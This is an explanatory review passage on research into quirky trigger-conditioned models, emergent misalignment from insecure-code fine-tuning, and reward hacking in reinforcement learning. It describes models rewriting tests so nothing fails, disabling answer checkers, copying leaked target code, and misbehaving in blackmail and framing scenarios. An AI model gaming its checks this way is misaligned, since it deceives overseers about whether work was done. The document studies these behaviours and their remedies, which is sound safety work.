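Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when the name was Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum counts as true when the first digit of the total is one too high, as in 25 + 31 = 66. For sentence pairs, Bob's answer is "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a negation word, a shortcut that also exists in MultiNLI. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models. The largest had 12 billion weights, and all are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

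The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct answer. In the main test, they trained the probe only on Alice's prompts and then evaluated it on Bob's. The model gives the correct answer on Alice's prompts, so a probe could fit its training data by detecting either what is true or what the model is about to answer, and only Bob's prompts distinguish the two.

Probes could extract little from the early layers. In the middle layers, they mostly kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, even though the model gave Bob's answer. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe reached 95 percent of the best above-chance score on prompts like those it was trained on. This rule doesn't require correct answers to Bob's questions, which would be unavailable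 in practice.

They summarised each probe by how much of a gap it closed:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The best method, which uses activations for the prompt followed by each possible answer, recovered 89 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. When trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 percent.

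| Task | Bob's rule | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Negation word means "contradict" | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% |
| Product reviews | Any word from a list of positive words means "positive" | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Subtraction | First digit one too high | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Squares | First digit one too high | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Average over the tasks | | 0.53 | 0.87 | 75% |

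On Bob's sentence pairs and reviews, the quirky models behave like shortcut image classifiers. Their answers follow surface words, but their activations still encode what the sentences mean, much as the Waterbirds networks encoded the bird when the background decided the answer. However, the Waterbirds networks mostly got the core feature from pretraining, while fine-tuning trained the quirky models to answer correctly on all of Alice's prompts. Because they kept using the feature, this design can't show whether an unused feature would fade, as it did with the coloured shapes.

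For arithmetic, the model may compute the true answer as a step towards Bob's wrong one. The most direct way to check whether 66 is Bob's total for 25 + 31 is to work out the correct sum, 56, first. This can't fully explain the probes' success, because they also did well on sentence pairs and reviews, where Bob's rules need only a word list.

The later layers also retained information about the correct answer. A probe fitted to the correct answers on Bob's prompts reached an AUC of about 0.862 on the final activations, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Like a new last layer on Waterbirds, that probe was trained with labels for the conflict inputs. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts lacked those labels, so its training did not steer it away from the model's output.

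To test whether the model uses the answer that a probe decodes, Mallen and colleagues changed the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

where μ is the average activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. This turns a strong "true" along w into an equally strong "false" and leaves everything else alone. When w was simply the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, the change affected the model's answers much more than when w came from logistic regression. Even so, the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where that direction transferred best. The researchers suspect that the altered activations were too unlike normal ones for the later layers to handle. The experiment gives only weak evidence that the middle-layer truth signal drives the answers, but a probe can be useful for reading out the truth without such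 a link.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual patterns in the probe scores across layers. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. On the capital-city and book-author tasks, where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, the detector still scored well above chance. It may therefore respond partly to the name in the prompt and not only to signs that the model is about to give a wrong answer.

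The probes probably benefit from the models' artificial training, in which a name indicates which rule applies and the right and wrong rules get equal training. A model that had learned a wrong rule by accident might use it on every prompt and be wrong only where people can't check. Mallen and colleagues describe this case but did not test it. Later work has used other deliberately built models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word never appeared in the model's training data or prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by reading its activations.

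### Blocking an unwanted persona during fine-tuning

Bob's prompts gave the quirky models many conflict examples, but some other fine-tuning sets contain none. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to broad bad behaviour.

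Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat emergent misalignment as a form of shortcut learning. Every training example contains both a task, writing insecure code, and a persona, someone who hides malicious intent. The data don't determine which of the two the model should learn, and the difference appears only when the model responds on other topics. As evidence that the persona matters, they cite a control by Betley and colleagues in which the same insecure code had an educational purpose and the misalignment did not appear.

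Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed one intervention in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a chosen direction from the activations during training so that fine-tuning can't use it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that someone first has to label the unwanted concept, and that the pretrained model may need the same direction for legitimate tasks. Their method changes the gradients instead.

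1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small correction ΔW to it.
2. Split each ΔW into components by singular value decomposition and keep the largest. It consists of a direction v that the correction reads from the layer's input and a direction u that it writes to the output.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along this component: g ← g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

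In the two-weight network with cows and camels, the gradient method would be like holding the ground's weight at its pretrained value while the animal's weight keeps changing. Concept ablation would instead set s to 0 throughout training. The gradient method blocks new reliance on the persona but keeps any that existed before fine-tuning.

The largest component should match the persona because every example pushes the weights towards it in the same direction. The pushes for the task scatter over many sub-skills, such as different kinds of security hole. Under the paper's assumptions, the overlap between the component found and the true persona is at least

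1 − 2m/(a√r) − a noise term that shrinks with more data

where a is the average strength of the persona's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. With invented values of a = 5m and r = 16, the overlap is at least 0.9 before noise.

The guarantee holds only when the persona is the stronger signal, and fine-tuning doesn't always make it so. In Sun and Troitskii's classification experiments, the shortcut was mostly in the smaller components, which this method ignores. The two cases may differ because a persona affects every example, while a shortcut in classification data accompanies the task only part of the time.

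For the insecure-code test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights and collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0 percent of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with none after fine-tuning with their method. On held-out coding prompts, 92.3 percent of completions still contained vulnerabilities with their method, compared with 93.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9 percent before any, so the model had learned the narrow task without the persona. However, zero misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent, and eight questions cover few of the topics where a persona could appear.

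The result depended on which direction the researchers blocked. When they blocked one estimated from labelled good and bad answers, misalignment was 0.6 percent after one pass through the data but 3.3 percent after two. They think the model learned to encode the persona in other directions.

Two more experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one, the fine-tuning data were 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice, and the test was again the eight general questions. The intended task was to give this wrong advice, so the task score measures how closely the model reproduces it on medical prompts. In the other, the data were Reddit documents about personal finance, 70 percent of them right-leaning, and the test used political topics such as immigration and gun control.

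| Method | Misaligned answers | Medical task score (0–5) | Chance of a right-leaning answer | Quality of financial advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Direction removed from activations in training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Direction removed only when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| Direction blocked in the gradients | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

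Blocking the gradients gave the best tradeoff in both experiments. Removing the direction only when the model answers cut misalignment slightly further, but it halved the medical task score and made the model refuse 65 of 800 general prompts. The third row applies concept ablation with the researchers' own direction, so it doesn't show how well the original method would perform. Financial advice got worse under every method, though the new method limited the decline.

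The procedure never shows the model a prompt on which the two explanations disagree. Instead, it relies on the assumption that the unwanted rule is the strongest influence shared across the training examples. If that assumption is wrong, the largest component may belong to the task, so the researchers suggest inspecting it before deciding whether to block it.

Other work has looked for simpler ways to keep a behaviour narrow. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning changed every layer, unwanted spread increased with learning, and this relationship was consistent across model families and sizes. Changing hyperparameters or adding regularisation generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing the learning. Fine-tuning only the final three layers could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) varied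 the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and found that behaviour learned under a prompt far from the model's default persona spread less to other contexts.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained checkpoint. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. As with the hundred copies of BERT, the fine-tuning data alone did not determine what the model learned.

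### From solving problems to satisfying the grader

Reinforcement learning can favor the shortcut over the core feature, because the training may reward the shortcut directly. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting how a task is scored, without doing the task. Unlike the proxy goal in CoinRun, a working exploit earns the reward every time, so conflict examples don't train the model out of using it.

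*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) recorded when this shift happens. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the test function, though no prompt suggested it. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Training ran for 200 steps, and both models went through the same three phases in five separate runs.

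- *Steps 0 to 10.* Many attempts rewrote the tests from the start, but the new tests still contained checks that the model's own program failed.
- *Steps 10 to 25.* The models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
- *From about step 25.* Rewriting came back with a version that worked. The new tests only printed a message, so nothing could fail, and this soon dominated training.

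The parity networks ended up relying on the core feature, but these models ended up relying on the shortcut, probably because the shortcut took some skill to carry out and honest solving earned reward too rarely for the models to learn it. Two further experiments support the second reason. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, although Llama still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, a tighter limit made the hacking start sooner.

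The next table shows what else changed. The researchers measured hacking with tests the model could rewrite, and problem-solving with tests it could not. HumanEval and MBPP are standard sets of programming problems that were not used in training.

| Model and training | Hacking | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
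| Phi-4-mini, tests open | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, tests open, with penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests protected | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests open | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests open, with penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% | 41.8% |

Honest performance nearly vanished on problems like those in training but fell much less on the other two sets. Phi-4-mini therefore kept most of its programming ability but stopped using it where hacking had worked. The table compares models that were trained differently, so part of the gap may be skill that the hacking models never gained rather than skill they lost.

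Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence in each pair describing an easy but illegitimate solution. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a "shortcut" direction. As hacking spread, the models' activations moved along this direction, and their position along it separated hacking attempts from others with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and coding style gave AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, and a direction for deception tracked hacking only weakly. This is a correlation, and the shortcut direction may reflect how the model represents the rewritten tests more than what causes it to write them.

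Their remedy uses the direction to reduce the reward of suspicious attempts during training. If z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the group's average, an attempt with positive z receives

new reward = reward × (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

and others keep their reward. The constant α turned out to matter a great deal. On Phi-4-mini, hacking fell only to 84.0 percent with α = 1 but to 24.9 percent with α = 2. The formula suggests why. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. At z = 1 it keeps 0.94 points when α is 1, still more than the 0.5 that an honest failure earns. When α is 2, every attempt with an above-average score gets less than nothing, so an honest failure pays better.

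The remedy acted throughout training, so the experiments do not show whether a model that already hacks can unlearn hacking. Without a remedy, Wu and Tang saw only a temporary return to honest solving, before step 25. A cheaper penalty, based on another language model's judgement of whether an attempt exploited the grader, lowered hacking almost as far, to 31.6 and 23.6 percent.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can also edit the file that checks its answer. The training reward depends on that check, and the researchers separately compute whether the answer is right. Only two of eight ready-made models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2 percent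 happened to cheat. Most of the resistant models then learned to cheat, and two did so in over 80 percent of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B never did.

The fine-tuning data contained a few cheating examples because the researchers kept every example that passed the check, which is common practice. These examples also affected how models cheated. One model trained on them always disabled the check, while a model that discovered cheating on its own changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The shortcut succeeded in these rare examples, unlike in the rare conflict examples in image datasets, and reinforcement learning amplified the shortcut.

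Wu and Tang left the tests open on purpose, and they say that real systems are seldom set up that way. Developers' reports show that models also find openings that nobody intended. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models recovered the target code from leftover files instead of writing it. On one set of coding tasks, this happened in 12.33 percent of all attempts and 42.84 percent of rewarded attempts. The developers then removed the leaks they had identified. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, also describes a tendency to reward hacking in early experiments. Its developers added training examples on alignment and had the environments searched for exploits, which uncovered many that their clean-up procedures had missed. Both reports are developers' accounts of their own systems, and the counts cover only the exploits they recognised.

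Reward hacking may also spread beyond the tasks where a model learns it. Anthropic researchers studied this in a November 2025 paper, but they used the company's own training environments, so outsiders can't rerun the experiments exactly. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that no correct program could pass, and a system prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Honest solutions therefore received no reward, an extreme case of the scarcity that Wu and Tang studied. The hacking rate reached about 100 percent within 24 training steps.

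Misaligned behaviour rose as models learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to. The measure averaged ten scores, including one for a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one for a scenario in which it could frame a colleague. Stating in the training prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case prevented most of the spread. The model still learned to hack, but it scored about the same as models that had not. As in the educational version of the insecure code, the examples stay the same and the framing removes the harmful explanation.

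Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the framing in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning, and judged its own hacks more kindly. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's statements about hacking poorly predicted how further training would change it.

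The evidence for this spread is thinner than the evidence for hacking itself. Jose and Stastny used one model, one environment and four or five runs per condition. They also report that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the reframing prompt on the models it tested.
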